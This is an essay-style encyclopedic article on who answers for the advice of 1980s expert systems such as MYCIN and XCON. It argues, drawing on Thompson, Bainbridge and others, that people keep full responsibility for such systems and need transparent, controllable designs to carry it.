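# Human responsibility for knowledge-based systems, and transparent, reconstructable behaviour as a design requirement

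## Knowledge-based systems and the people who answer for them

A knowledge-based system is a computer program that solves problems by applying a reasoning procedure to explicitly stored knowledge. When the knowledge comes from specialists, such as physicians or geologists, the program is usually called an expert system. American researchers began building the first expert systems in the mid-1960s, and by the late 1980s companies were using them for tasks such as diagnosing faults in machinery and configuring computers.

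Most knowledge-based systems gave advice, and a physician or an engineer decided what to do about it. But several people had shaped that advice, and if it was wrong and someone was harmed, it was often unclear which of them should answer for it. Some designers and critics concluded that people must answer for everything such a system does, and that they can do so only if its reasoning is visible, its structure is open to inspection and change, and its records are good enough to reconstruct its past actions.

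### Knowledge base and inference engine

The knowledge base is the store of facts and rules about a subject. The inference engine is the procedure that selects rules and applies them to the facts of a case. Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984), in *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, describe the rules in MYCIN, their program for advising physicians on infections, as conditional statements: if there is evidence that A and B are true, conclude that there is evidence that C is true. Here are two much simplified rules in that form:

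- Rule 1: If the bacteria are round and grow in chains, then there is evidence that they are streptococci.
- Rule 2: If the bacteria are streptococci, then penicillin is a candidate drug.

An inference engine can run these rules in either direction. In forward chaining, it starts from the data. A laboratory report of round bacteria in chains satisfies Rule 1, whose conclusion satisfies Rule 2, and the engine adds penicillin to the list. In backward chaining, it starts from a goal, here determining whether penicillin is a candidate. By Rule 2, it is a candidate if the bacteria are streptococci, and by Rule 1, they are streptococci if they are round and grow in chains. No rule determines their shape, so the program prompts the user for it. Both methods use the same logic, but a backward-chaining program prompts the user for the facts it needs, while a forward-chaining one works through whatever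 data it has.

A conventional program also contains knowledge, but the programmer has worked it into the procedure. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, give the example of a payroll program, which contains a good deal of knowledge about accounting and taxes but can use it only to work out pay. Anyone who wanted tax advice from the same knowledge, such as how much two more deductions would save, would have to recode the program. A payroll system with its tax rules in a knowledge base could handle the question without recoding. Bobrow and colleagues admit that the boundary between the two kinds of program is imprecise. They also point out that a program can perform at a high level with no explicit knowledge, as an autopilot does. The difference is therefore whether a person can get at the knowledge and put it to another use, rather than how well the program performs.

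Many of the rules in a knowledge base are heuristics, or rules of thumb that usually work. Buchanan and Shortliffe explain the term with the example of a safe that has three dials. Trying every combination is an algorithm, and it will eventually open the safe. Listening for the tumblers to drop is a heuristic, which is much faster but isn't guaranteed to work. Few problems in medicine have practical algorithms, so a medical knowledge base consists largely of heuristics. A knowledge-based system can therefore give bad advice without any programming error, which matters a good deal when people ask who is at fault.

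### MYCIN and XCON

A group at Stanford University began work in 1972 on MYCIN, a program to help physicians choose drugs for infections. A laboratory usually needs 24 to 48 hours or more to identify the organism behind an infection, and a very sick patient can't wait that long, so the physician has to choose a drug on partial evidence. Buchanan and Shortliffe cite evidence that physicians often chose badly. In a review of 340 patients on antimicrobial drugs at a 500-bed community hospital, a panel of experts judged 13% of the treatment decisions rational and 66% clearly irrational. MYCIN chained backward from its goal, usually asking the physician 50 or 60 questions in a typed consultation, and then printed a recommended treatment.

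The closing chapter of the same book, *Major Lessons from This Work*, describes a knowledge base of 450 rules and about 1,000 further facts, with 120 organisms listed as possible causes. In the last of three evaluations, outside specialists rated MYCIN's conclusions on hard cases alongside those of Stanford physicians and students. They disagreed with MYCIN no more often than with Stanford's own infectious disease experts. The team had planned to test MYCIN on the wards but never did, and they retired the infectious disease knowledge base in 1978. The computers that could run MYCIN were expensive, its knowledge had gaps, and few physicians wanted to type all the answers it needed.

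XCON, which its builders first called R1, had the opposite history. Digital Equipment Corporation offered so many options for its computers that most orders were one of a kind, and someone had to make sure that the parts on each order would fit together and work. McDermott and a colleague from Carnegie-Mellon University took on the problem in December 1978 (McDermott, 1981, *The Formative Years*). Digital had already tried conventional programs. Bobrow and colleagues judged that those attempts failed at least partly because it was hard to understand how the pieces of the program interacted.

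McDermott had a prototype of about 250 rules by April 1979. By September it had about 750 rules and descriptions of 420 components. One rule, abridged, had the program do roughly the following: check for panel space if it was fitting modules into a box, the next module was a terminal multiplexer, and a suitable backplane (a board of slots) had enough free slots. That autumn six experts checked the program's output on 50 real orders. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and ten of them were in details finer than human configurers worked out. Digital put the program into regular use in January 1980, and by 1986 it had about 3,500 rules.

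Few of the early systems got past the prototype stage. Shadbolt (1989), in *Expert systems*, names six landmark programs, including MYCIN and XCON, and notes that four of them stopped there. The typical British system of the later 1980s was much smaller. It diagnosed faults in one piece of equipment, had fewer than 100 rules and ran on a personal computer.

### Utility, performance and transparency

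In *Research on Expert Systems* (March 1981), Bruce Buchanan, one of MYCIN's designers, distinguishes expert systems from other artificial intelligence programs by their utility, performance and transparency.

Utility means that the program does a job somebody needs done. Working out the structure of a molecule counts, but solving the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, doesn't. Buchanan ranked utility lowest and conceded that it might be more a personal bias than a definition. He called performance the hallmark. It requires the specialised knowledge that separates experts from novices. Much of that knowledge isn't in any textbook, so getting it into a program takes months or years.

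He used "transparency" to mean that people familiar with the problem must be able to understand the system, even if it does not reason the way a human expert does. He contrasted such systems with statistical pattern-recognition programs. These perform well on many important problems, but their users learn little from going back over the algebra.

Transparency in this sense was a design goal, and Buchanan didn't claim that anyone had fully reached it. In the same report he described the systems' explanations as "stylized", with MYCIN producing them in the same way for every user. This transparency also suits physicians, who are familiar with the problem, more than patients, hospital managers or judges, who may not be. Two of the weaknesses he listed bear directly on who should answer for a system. The programs contained little knowledge of their own scope and limits. And because nobody had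 a good way to keep the contributions of several experts consistent, one expert had to act as "knowledge czar" and watch over the whole knowledge base.

### The parties and what each can be asked to answer for

Buchanan and Shortliffe describe a simple division of labour, in which engineers help experts build a system that other people use to get advice. There are six parties if we include the organisations around them and the person affected by the advice.

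| Party | Part played | With MYCIN | With XCON |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Domain expert | Supplies the knowledge | Stanford specialists in infectious disease and clinical pharmacology | Digital's configuration experts |
| Knowledge engineer | Puts the knowledge into rules | Shortliffe, Buchanan and colleagues | McDermott, later Digital's own staff |
| Manufacturer | Produces and supplies the system | Stanford, as a research project | Carnegie-Mellon, then Digital |
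| Employer | Puts the system to work and directs its users | A hospital or practice, had it gone into use | Digital |
| User | Reads the output and acts on it | The treating physician | Digital's technical editors and plant staff |
| Person affected | Lives with the result | The patient | The customer |

People use several overlapping words for what these parties owe. Responsibility means having to answer for an action and its consequences. Accountability is the duty to explain and justify an action to others who can judge it and impose consequences. Liability is the legal duty to bear the cost of harm. Control is the ability to understand what a system does and to direct, stop or correct it in time to affect the outcome.

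The four don't always occur together. A hospital may have to pay for a mistake that none of its managers made. The author of a bad rule may be responsible for it but have no control over a consultation that takes place years later in another city. The definition of control includes understanding, so a user who can't tell good advice from bad has less control than it seems, even though they can always ignore the advice.

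### One wrong recommendation

McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, reports that when a user tells MYCIN that a patient has cholera bacteria in his intestines, the program recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before the two weeks were up, because the diarrhoea also needs treatment. McCarthy's patient was imaginary, but suppose a physician had followed this advice and a real patient had died.

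The domain expert has a fair defence, since tetracycline does work against the bacteria and the rules in the chain may all be true. The knowledge engineer has a weaker one, having decided what the program could represent. As McCarthy notes, MYCIN could represent bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics, but not illness or death. Still, a knowledge engineer isn't a physician and can hardly be expected to know which omissions are fatal. A manufacturer could reply that the program was meant for blood infections and meningitis, not cholera, but it accepted the entry and printed a treatment with no warning. The employer would have chosen to give the program to its staff.

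McCarthy assumed that the user, a physician, would know to treat the diarrhoea and would look elsewhere for how to do it. This is surely right for cholera, but it is less reassuring as a general answer, because MYCIN's designers wanted a substitute for infectious disease experts where none was within reach. The intended user was therefore a physician with less knowledge of the subject than the rules contained. McCarthy found that specialists disagreed about whether MYCIN was usable. Some thought it would be fit for sale if someone kept its knowledge up to date, while others thought it nowhere near usable because it could not detect its own limits. He thought they disagreed partly over whether doctors could be trusted to understand the documentation.

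Records of authorship don't settle the matter either. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the team stored each rule's author, date and justification as text for people to read. An investigator could use these records to trace a false rule to whoever wrote it, but the problem here is a missing rule, which has no authorship record.

Responsibility for other errors is divided differently. McCarthy also deliberately told MYCIN that a culture came from the amniotic fluid of a male patient, and the program accepted it. The user entered impossible data, and the designers had left out the check that would have caught it.

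Digital found a workable way to divide the work of repairing XCON. Staff sorted reported problems into wrong component descriptions, wrong configuration knowledge, missing configuration knowledge, bad input and confusion by the person reporting. Bobrow and colleagues write that for each of the first four, a specific person had the job of getting the right data and modifying the system. This arrangement did not settle who should answer for harm. Conditions were also favourable, since one company was both employer and maintainer, and a mistake usually resulted in a delayed computer.

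MYCIN's designers assumed that clinicians "have to take responsibility" for acting on its recommendations. But Margaret Boden of the University of Sussex, in Trappl and Vasko's *Papers for Task Force Meeting on Future and Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (1983), expected that legal responsibility for medical decisions might one day be assigned very differently. She also pointed out a difficulty that the table above does not show, which is that a system's original programmers may have retired or died by the time it needs evaluating or altering. In *Liability and risk management for defective expert systems*, Hyman treated the division of responsibility between the person acting on the advice and the manufacturer as a key issue. Mykytyn, Mykytyn and Slinkman (1990), in *Expert Systems*, warned that knowledge engineers, domain experts and users could all face legal scrutiny.

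### Advising and acting

In the cholera case, someone at least reads the recommendation before anything happens to the patient. In a closed loop, a system senses, decides and acts with no human step in between. Shadbolt reproduces a list of ten kinds of expert-system task that illustrates the difference. Diagnosis infers what is wrong and debugging prescribes a remedy, so both produce a statement that someone can choose whether to act on. Repair carries out the remedy, and control governs the behaviour of a whole system.

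MYCIN was clearly an advisory system. Even the program originally planned, which would have drawn patient data from three Stanford computers, would only have warned of inappropriate prescriptions. Closing the loop would have meant feeding MYCIN laboratory results automatically and connecting its output to, say, a drug pump. The rules could have stayed the same, but the physician who was going to notice the untreated diarrhoea would no longer be there. A user who doubts a piece of advice can stop it by doing nothing, whereas someone supervising a closed loop has to notice the error and step in before the action takes effect. Critics gave this as one reason for keeping such systems from acting alone. Boden also noted the technical difficulty that a system working in real time may have to drop what it is doing and switch quickly when something unexpected happens.

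Many arrangements fall in between. ONCOCIN, a later Stanford program, let physicians enter their own treatment plan and interrupted only when it rated the plan significantly worse than its own. XCON is harder to place. Nominally, it produced diagrams for people to use. But Digital had tested it to see whether it could replace human experts, and by 1986 it was configuring more than 97% of orders for VAX-11 computers while the technical editors spent their time on the interesting problems. It seems unlikely that anyone was working through the routine orders again. After enough correct outputs, a person who is still responsible for acting on them may no longer be deciding anything.

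## Why humans were to keep full responsibility

Unlimited responsibility is the position that humans are responsible for every action of a system, however complex or independent the system is. It contradicts the tempting conclusion that when people approve whatever a program produces, responsibility has passed to the program or nobody has it any more.

"Unlimited" refers to the range of actions that people must answer for, not the amount of money they might have to pay. A hospital could accept responsibility for every recommendation its program prints and still have a contract that caps its costs. Goebel, Scheller and Schmalz (1992), in *Rechtsprobleme von Expertensystemen*, a German study of the law on expert systems, point out that legal liability very often makes people pay for harm when, in ordinary speech, nobody would blame them. In VDI's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (1993), a report by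 the German engineers' association, P. Schreiber adds that responsibility includes the precautions people take beforehand, while liability mostly begins after the harm and nearly always shrinks to a question of money.

Unlimited responsibility requires that somebody answer for each action, but it leaves open who and how many, so the operator doesn't have to bear all of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* quotes the philosopher John Ladd, who wrote in 1989 that one person's responsibility doesn't rule out anyone else's, and that responsibility is often indirect and remote. In the cholera example, the physician could answer for relying on the recommendation, and the designers for letting the program print a treatment for a disease it wasn't meant to cover.

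It is hard to find an English or German text of the 1980s that states this position outright, though there may be one in the Scandinavian literature. Several authors each give part of the argument for it, but none seems to have set out the whole.

### The argument

1. When an act has serious consequences for other people, someone must answer for it.
2. A program can't answer for anything.
3. Nobody can establish that a program is competent in cases its designers didn't foresee.
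4. So a person must answer for everything the program does.
5. A person can answer for what a program does only if they have control over it.

The first two premises almost imply the fourth, but they leave room to argue that when a thoroughly tested program occasionally fails in a way nobody could have foreseen, the failure is an accident, like a lightning strike. The third premise is meant to rule out this argument. If nobody can establish how a program will behave in unforeseen cases, then whoever puts it to work knowingly takes a chance on those cases and has to answer for the results.

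The fifth premise turns a moral claim into a design requirement. If people must answer for everything a system does, and can answer only for what they control, they shouldn't run a system that nobody controls. Even if they can't control a system's behaviour once it is in use, they can control the decision to use it. This counts against the opposite argument, that nobody answers for the harm because nobody controlled the system (later writers called this a responsibility gap).

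Thompson's *Empowering Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (1985) gave the fullest defence of the third premise. It argued against letting machines act alone but didn't work out who should answer for them if they did. Fischer and Herczeg's *Wissensbasierte Systeme und Mensch-Computer-Kommunikation* (1986) came closest to the fifth premise. It called it intolerable that people based important decisions on a program's statements when, in many cases, nobody could check how the program had arrived at them. It wanted ways to have the statements justified, which is a narrower demand than unlimited responsibility. On the fourth premise, Michael Rader and Bernd Wingert, who edited the study by Goebel and colleagues, wrote in their preface that the decisive question is whether we want to let systems act autonomously, rather than whether autonomous systems will exist. On this view, people grant a machine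 its independence, so they can hardly use that independence as an excuse.

The second premise is less obvious than it looks. Schreiber cites Schopenhauer's view that to be responsible is to have been able to act otherwise. He remarks that any real AI product has this ability, although he doesn't think this makes it a person. In the same VDI report, Jürgen Seetzen wrote that he couldn't see how AI products would ever become capable of responsible action, but admitted that there is no simple logical proof that machines will never match people. The premise only has to hold for the systems of the 1980s, which is easier to defend. MYCIN could print the rules it had used, which is part of accounting for a decision, but no penalty could matter to it, and even switching it off would have been a loss only to Stanford.

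### Thompson's case against empowering machines

Henry Thompson, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, noted that professionals such as doctors and pilots go through a recognised process of training and evaluation before society empowers them to make unsupervised decisions that significantly affect others. He asked what the equivalent would be for a program. He was thinking of special-purpose systems that engineers might soon create by removing the person from an existing loop, as in reactor control, medical treatment or the command of nuclear weapons. Further off, he imagined automatic bus driving and automatic courts. He argued that nobody should ever empower such systems to act autonomously, because no test could adequately establish their competence. He held this view even though he assumed that people could in principle build a machine with any aspect of human intelligence.

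Some systems can't be tested in the field. Thompson's clearest example is launch on warning, in which a system fires nuclear missiles as soon as its sensors indicate an attack. A realistic test would need an attack, or something the system couldn't distinguish from one, and a wrong decision would start a war. The same difficulty affects any system that has to respond quickly to rare events, and it gets worse the more harm a wrong decision would do.

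The alternative is to test the system in a simulation. Thompson objected that the people who build the simulation use the same categories as the specification, so the test can't reveal that the categories are wrong. Suppose the specification for a reactor controller describes the reactor by its temperature, pressure and coolant flow. The simulator generates thousands of combinations of the three, and the controller handles every one correctly. If the position of some valve also matters but nobody thought of it, both the specification and the simulation will omit it, and the controller will still pass. A mathematical proof that the program is correct doesn't help, because it only shows that the program meets the specification. Thompson made an exception for systems simple enough to test in every possible situation.

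People long ago let the thermostat control the furnace, and he explains why they were right to. A failure does little harm. Physical law and demonstration convince us that the switch opens and closes with the temperature. Temperature is also, obviously, almost always the only thing that matters in deciding whether the furnace should be on. One exception is a gas leak, when the furnace should stay off however cold the house is.

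With more complicated systems, these exceptions become harder to dismiss. Thompson described people's doubts about such systems as questions beginning "But what if...", each pointing to something the specification left out. He used the term general intelligence for a person's ability to bring in a consideration that normally doesn't matter. A special-purpose system can use only the considerations its designers gave it. In 1960, BMEWS, the American early-warning radar, raised an alert because of echoes from the rising moon. Thompson cited this and the 1965 power failure on the East Coast of the United States as cases where a system performed to specification and was still wrong. McCarthy's cholera patient is a similar case, because MYCIN could not represent the fact that the patient was dying.

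Thompson concluded that safely automating any sufficiently complex task with an appreciable impact on people requires at least "quasi-human general intelligence". This does not solve the problem, because someone must then test for general intelligence. The best-known candidate is the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. Thompson thought it might do for academic purposes, but asked whether you would bet your life on it. Almost by definition, nobody can reliably test the ability to cope with the unexpected.

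Thompson then asked what we would want from a machine that judged criminal cases. Besides knowing the law, a good judge recognises the responsibility of the role and is merciful partly because of what judge and defendant have in common. Thompson called this moral sensibility and traced it to human spirituality, which he thought AI researchers were gravely mistaken not to take seriously. The only test he would trust was whether the machine could pass as human in ordinary life.

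This last step seems too strong. Thompson required any automatic decision-making system to pass the same test, but it isn't clear why a system that controls a reactor would need mercy, even though a judge does. His argument about specifications depends only on the weaker claim that somebody must be able to notice what the designers left out.

### The power grid exception

Thompson acknowledged in a footnote that how much risk to accept for the benefits of automation is a moral and political decision. He measured risk by multiplying the probability of each outcome by its harm and adding the results. In an invented example, a failure with a one in 1,000 chance each year of killing ten people contributes 0.01 expected deaths a year. A failure with a one in a million chance each year of killing ten million people contributes ten, which is a thousand times as many even though the failure is a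 thousand times less likely.

Thompson thought automating the power grid was probably worth the risk. Its past performance suggested that it would usually work, and a failure would cause great inconvenience but probably few deaths. He judged launch on warning intolerable, because nobody could test it effectively and the harm from a failure would be enormous.

His exception for automating the power grid fits poorly with the rest of his paper, since the 1965 blackout was one of his own examples of a system failing because of its specification. The position he defends is therefore weaker than his statement that nobody should ever empower such systems. When nobody can certify a system, people have to decide whether they can accept the harm it might do. They also have to estimate the probability of failures nobody has thought of. Years of operation give a rough estimate for a power grid, but nothing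 comparable exists for launch on warning.

Wolfgang Bibel, a German AI researcher, refused to make this calculation for the gravest cases. In *The Technological Change of Reality*, Bibel (1988) wrote that even the slightest risk of a hardware or software error causing a nuclear exchange was unjustifiable, and that automatic decisions that could endanger the whole world should be ruled out. Thompson's approach is compatible with unlimited responsibility as long as the people who accept a risk also answer for it. They can't excuse a failure afterwards as unforeseeable, because they knew they were accepting the risk of unforeseeable failures.

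### Weizenbaum's objection

Thompson's argument would fail if someone found an adequate test. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave a reason that doesn't depend on testing. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he claimed that people should make some decisions themselves, even if computers could make them.

Rosenberg (1988), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society*, quotes several passages from Weizenbaum's book. In one, Weizenbaum distinguishes two kinds of computer application that people should either avoid altogether or approach with the utmost caution. He calls the first kind "simply obscene" and gives the example of connecting an animal's visual system and brain to a computer. In another passage, he objects to speech recognition because it would remove the main obstacle to mass telephone surveillance, the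 labour of listening to the calls. Rosenberg reports that AI researchers treated this as paranoia. Both objections would apply even if the systems made no errors, and an error-free speech recogniser would, if anything, worry Weizenbaum more.

In a court, this reasoning suggests that defendants are entitled to be sentenced by someone who can answer for the decision, even if a program would reach the same one. Anyone who cares only about outcomes will disagree, and it is hard to see what evidence could settle the matter. The reasoning also applies to only part of what knowledge-based systems did, since nobody is wronged when XCON rather than a person picks the parts for a computer. Weizenbaum's claim therefore gives a reason to keep certain decisions away from machines, but unlimited responsibility also has to cover the decisions that people hand over.

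### Three cases

Suppose a physician follows a program's wrong advice and the patient dies. The family deserves an answer, but the program can only print its rules. If the designers hadn't foreseen the patient's condition, their tests would probably have missed the error. If they had foreseen it, they could have found the error, so they have less of an excuse. In both cases people can answer for the death, because the physician relied on the advice and others wrote the program and put it into use.

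Goebel and colleagues report that German courts expected doctors to know at least roughly how their equipment worked and to keep it under control. They doubted that doctors could do this for errors in a program's content, since a user may have no way to tell that the program needs attention. A faulty rule can produce a recommendation that looks just like a good one. A physician who receives such a recommendation can refuse it but may see no reason to, so much of the responsibility belongs to the people who could have checked the rule.

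Suppose the advice is right, but the physician overrides it and the patient dies. Someone must still answer for the death, and here it is clearly the physician, because the program only printed a recommendation. It hardly matters that the program can't answer for itself. The physician can cite the premise about unforeseen cases in defence, since this patient might have been one for whom the program fails. But the physician also had full control in the ordinary sense, and still chose wrongly.

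Goebel and colleagues considered a harder version of this case, in which a medical system is so good that accepted medical practice requires doctors to consult it, and it contradicts the doctor's own diagnosis. They expected courts either to side with a conscientious, orthodox doctor or to require a second opinion. They thought neither would really solve the problem, because the underlying question is which method is better. Making doctors answer for both kinds of mistake may also lead them to choose whichever course will be easier to defend afterwards. If the system is well regarded, that will usually mean agreeing with it.

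In the third case, the system acts faster than anyone can intervene. For example, a program running a power grid might cut off a city's electricity within a second, and people might die as a result. Someone must answer for the deaths, and the program can't. The doubt about unforeseen cases is also strongest here, because emergencies that need such a quick response tend to be rare and hard to test. But nobody could have stopped the program in that second, so the conclusion that a person must answer for everything seems to conflict with the premise that answering requires control. The engineer Mike Cooley quotes a warning by Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, that human criticism of machines may be ineffective "until long after it is relevant".

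The conflict goes away if control includes what people did earlier. Engineers chose to connect the program to the switches, and they could have limited how much of the grid it could disconnect. They and the managers who approved the plan can answer for those choices. The argument implies that nobody should build a system for which no earlier precaution would be enough. Adding a person at the last moment may not help, because someone who can only press a button when a light comes on isn't really supervising the system. Thompson thought it unlikely that any system, whether human, machine or a combination, could rationally be required to identify and respond to a missile attack within eight minutes.

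### Assigning responsibility by competence

Morgan proposed instead to assess how competent a machine is and assign responsibility accordingly. Hospitals treat their staff in a similar way. A newly qualified doctor may do some things alone and others only under supervision, and gains more independence with experience. It seems arbitrary to refuse any such increase in independence to a program with an excellent record.

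One reply is that the assessment would cover only the cases the assessors thought of, which is the problem Thompson described. This is a matter of degree, and a long record of real use would partly answer it. A more serious problem is that competence and responsibility are different. A hospital that lets a junior doctor work alone can later call on that doctor to explain a death, and the doctor can lose the right to practise. If the hospital assigns the same share of responsibility to a program, nobody takes on that share.

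Morgan's idea is more convincing as a guide to how much people should check. After XCON had configured thousands of orders correctly, it was reasonable for Digital's staff to stop examining each new order. The company would still have had to answer to a customer whose computer arrived with a part missing.

### The human record

One could object that it is unfair to compare programs with an ideal standard instead of with the people they would replace, who make many mistakes. A patient might reasonably have preferred MYCIN, given how well it did in its last evaluation and how badly physicians at one community hospital chose drugs.

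Thompson conceded an important part of this objection. When society empowers doctors, judges, pilots or teachers, it takes for granted that they have general intelligence and can handle the unexpected, and barely tests for either. He was therefore demanding proof from machines that nobody demands from people. His defence was that human candidates have already shown these abilities by taking part in ordinary life, which is why he wanted machines to pass the same test. This is partly reasonable, but people also miss things in emergencies, and an ordinary life is weak evidence of how someone will react to a reactor fault.

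Bibel also trusted people less than his remarks on nuclear weapons might suggest. He thought an effective worldwide legal system was more likely to come about with machines than with people alone, because people would pursue their own interests and lose credibility.

In practice, the comparison is often between people with a machine and people without one. Rosenberg mentions the Iranian airliner that an American warship shot down in 1988. The ship had the most sophisticated electronics available but failed to distinguish the airliner from a much smaller fighter aircraft. He also asks whether a commander would be better off without such equipment, but we can't answer that from this incident alone.

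A fair comparison would have to count rare, strange failures as well as ordinary ones, and the MYCIN evaluation was too small and narrow for that. If a program still did better overall, that would be a strong reason to use it and would undermine a blanket ban on autonomous systems. But it wouldn't show that people are no longer responsible for the deaths the program causes, since even a surgeon with the best record in the country has to explain the operations that go wrong.

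### Many hands

The argument requires "a person" to answer for harm, but a large system has many makers, and it may be impossible to find one whose contribution caused the harm. Writers on ethics call this the problem of many hands. Goebel and colleagues describe how it arises in expert systems. The developer who coordinates the project can't judge the medical content or vouch for the programming. The domain expert and the programmer each lack the knowledge to check the other's work. A correct knowledge base can give wrong results because of the inference engine, and vice versa, so making one person answer for each component doesn't help much. The knowledge engineer links the expert and the programmer but can't fully make up for what either doesn't know.

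German politicians also took an interest in the question. The parliamentary commission that published *Chancen und Risiken des Einsatzes von Expertensystemen in Produktion und Medizin* (Deutscher Bundestag, 1990) heard twelve experts on responsibility and liability. According to Rader and Wingert, the commission could do little more in its final report than raise the problems.

Bibel thought anonymous responsibility was a crucial part of what made modern technology frightening. Writing about environmental damage, he said people could easily put things right if they could identify the responsible person. He thought it was a mistake to blame individuals or professions for the damage, though he didn't mean to acquit anyone. With an expert system, even a known author may be unable to repair a fault, because it may come from the way several people's work fits together.

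One answer is for the parties to share responsibility without dividing it. Schreiber summarises a thesis by M. Gatzemeier that responsibility is indivisible, but that what each person must do about it depends on how much influence they have. Schreiber argued similarly that even if the law made the operator responsible, the operator could accept this only with the manufacturer's support, including built-in warnings when the product was exceeding its competence. He thought this pointed towards collective responsibility, and noted that legal practice avoids that where possible for the sake of certainty.

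When everyone shares responsibility, each party may wait for another to act. An organisation can prevent some of this by assigning duties in advance, as Digital did for XCON by giving specific people the job of fixing each kind of error. Someone also has to answer for the decision to put the whole system into use. That person won't understand every part of it, but can refuse to go ahead until the others have explained their parts and shown how they tested them together.

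## What control requires of the person in charge

The argument for unlimited responsibility depends on control because it is unfair to make people answer for what they can't influence. But "control" can mean anything from flying an aircraft by hand to sitting beside an emergency stop. Someone really has control of a system only if they meet five conditions:

- They know what state the system is in.
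- They understand why it is doing what it does.
- They have enough time to decide.
- They have the skill and the authority to intervene.
- They have an alternative, meaning some other course of action that is at least tolerable.

Suppose a program runs a vessel in a chemical plant. When it calculates that the pressure should come down, a light goes on at the operator's desk, and she has ten seconds to press a button that opens a valve. Although the decision is formally hers, the light is either on or off, so she can't tell a slight excess of pressure from a runaway reaction. She doesn't know which readings set it off, so she can't recognise a false alarm, and ten seconds isn't long enough to find out. She has never run the vessel by hand, and her instructions are to press the button whenever the light goes on. She has no other way to intervene. Fixing only one of these problems would hardly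 help, since with an hour to decide but no more information, she would still press the button.

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) compared an operator who only carries out a computer's instructions to a transducer, a device that converts one kind of signal into another. She pointed out that the computer could just as well activate a more reliable transducer.

Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, ask designers to provide observability and directability, so that users can see what the automation is doing and will do next, and can easily redirect it when they see a need. Someone who has no time or doesn't know what to look for may still be unable to control a system that offers both.

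An off switch is an alternative only if the system can be switched off safely. Bainbridge notes that an aircraft in flight has to be stabilised rather than shut down. Davis, in *Robustness and Transparency in Intelligent Systems*, discusses a space station that would rely on automation for critical systems such as life support. Its designers couldn't anticipate every contingency, and a failure could have grave consequences. He concluded that such systems must be transparent and robust, meaning able to deal with unanticipated events.

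### The tasks automation leaves behind

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial process control, with some examples from aircraft. She described designers who regard operators as unreliable and try to eliminate them. These designers automate what they can and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, often with little support. The main tasks are watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

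Taking over from an automatic system requires manual skills that go unused while it runs. Experienced operators move a process to a new level with very few adjustments, while beginners make it swing back and forth around the target. These skills fade without practice, so an expert who has spent years watching an automatic system may have become a beginner again. People usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal operation. According to *The ironies of human factors* (2025), unskilled supervisors wouldn't understand what they were looking at and would be useless if they had to take over.

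Knowledge of the process has the same weakness, since people build it by trying things and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it. Someone who has to take over suddenly must act on very little information.

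According to 1950 research on vigilance that Bainbridge cited, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't guarantee attention either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

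Even an alert operator may be unable to check the computer. Managers install it because it decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account, so nobody can verify in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if human judgement wasn't good enough to make those decisions, there is little reason to think it is good enough to overrule them. Bainbridge called the operator's task impossible. MYCIN's intended users were in a similar position, since its rules contained more knowledge about infections than they had.

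Her remedies all have drawbacks. Operators could run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so the training has to teach general strategies. Where operators must follow the computer's decisions in detail, it should make them by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if this is less efficient. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the process. She also thought that the most successful systems might need the most spending on operator training, because their operators rarely get to intervene.

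Some of the studies Bainbridge reviewed favour automation. In one, people controlled a single loop better by hand, but in a cockpit simulator with much more to attend to, overall control was better with an autopilot. Her argument is therefore mainly against giving people whatever work is left over and assuming they can do it.

### Fischer and Herczeg's division of labour

Fischer and Herczeg wanted designers to decide deliberately what the human should do. They called a system symbiotic if a person and a computer use it to do together what neither could do alone, and they listed the main contributions of each:

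| The human | The machine |
| --- | --- |
| Supplies the goals | Serves as an external memory |
| Uses broad general knowledge and past experience | Provides levels of abstraction |
| Defines the subproblems and how they are related | Checks the effects of changes and looks for inconsistencies |
| Combines knowledge from different fields | Shows the consequences of the user's assumptions |
| Reasons by analogy | Draws attention to important events |
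| Chooses suitable representations | Presents complex information from several perspectives and hides irrelevant detail |
| Checks partial solutions | Lets the user undo actions |
| | Generates dynamic behaviour from static descriptions |

They warned against the opposite arrangement, in which a largely automatic system uses people as stopgaps. They wrote that studies of pilots and nuclear power station staff had shown that people perform considerably worse in a passive role. Someone who constantly has too little to do stops following the work mentally and so can't step in when necessary. They gave no figures, but their explanation agrees with Bainbridge's.

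Control probably depends most on the person in charge checking partial solutions. Someone who defines the subproblems and checks each result knows roughly where an error might be and stays in practice, whereas someone who sees only the final answer has to accept or reject it as a whole.

Engineers called lists like this Fitts lists, after the psychologist Paul Fitts, and used them to assign people and machines the tasks each did best. Bainbridge had already reported the objection that such lists leave out how the two will work together and how the human will keep up skill and motivation. Fischer and Herczeg partly avoid this objection, because they involve the human from setting the goals to checking the results. But a list can't show how often the person and the machine need to exchange information, or who decides what happens next.

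### Woods and the joint cognitive system

In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), David Woods described a typical consultation with an imaginary expert system. The user starts the session, and the machine then controls which data the user gathers. It offers a solution and may justify it if asked. The user accepts or overrides the solution. Woods left readers to judge how closely real systems resembled this one, but the description fits MYCIN well.

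He observed that designers of such a system use the human as an interface between the machine and its environment. The person collects the input data and filters out bad solutions. When users disliked this role, designers tended to treat it as a problem of acceptance. Some even proposed letting physicians enter facts they considered important but the program would not use, which would give them a feeling of influence without control.

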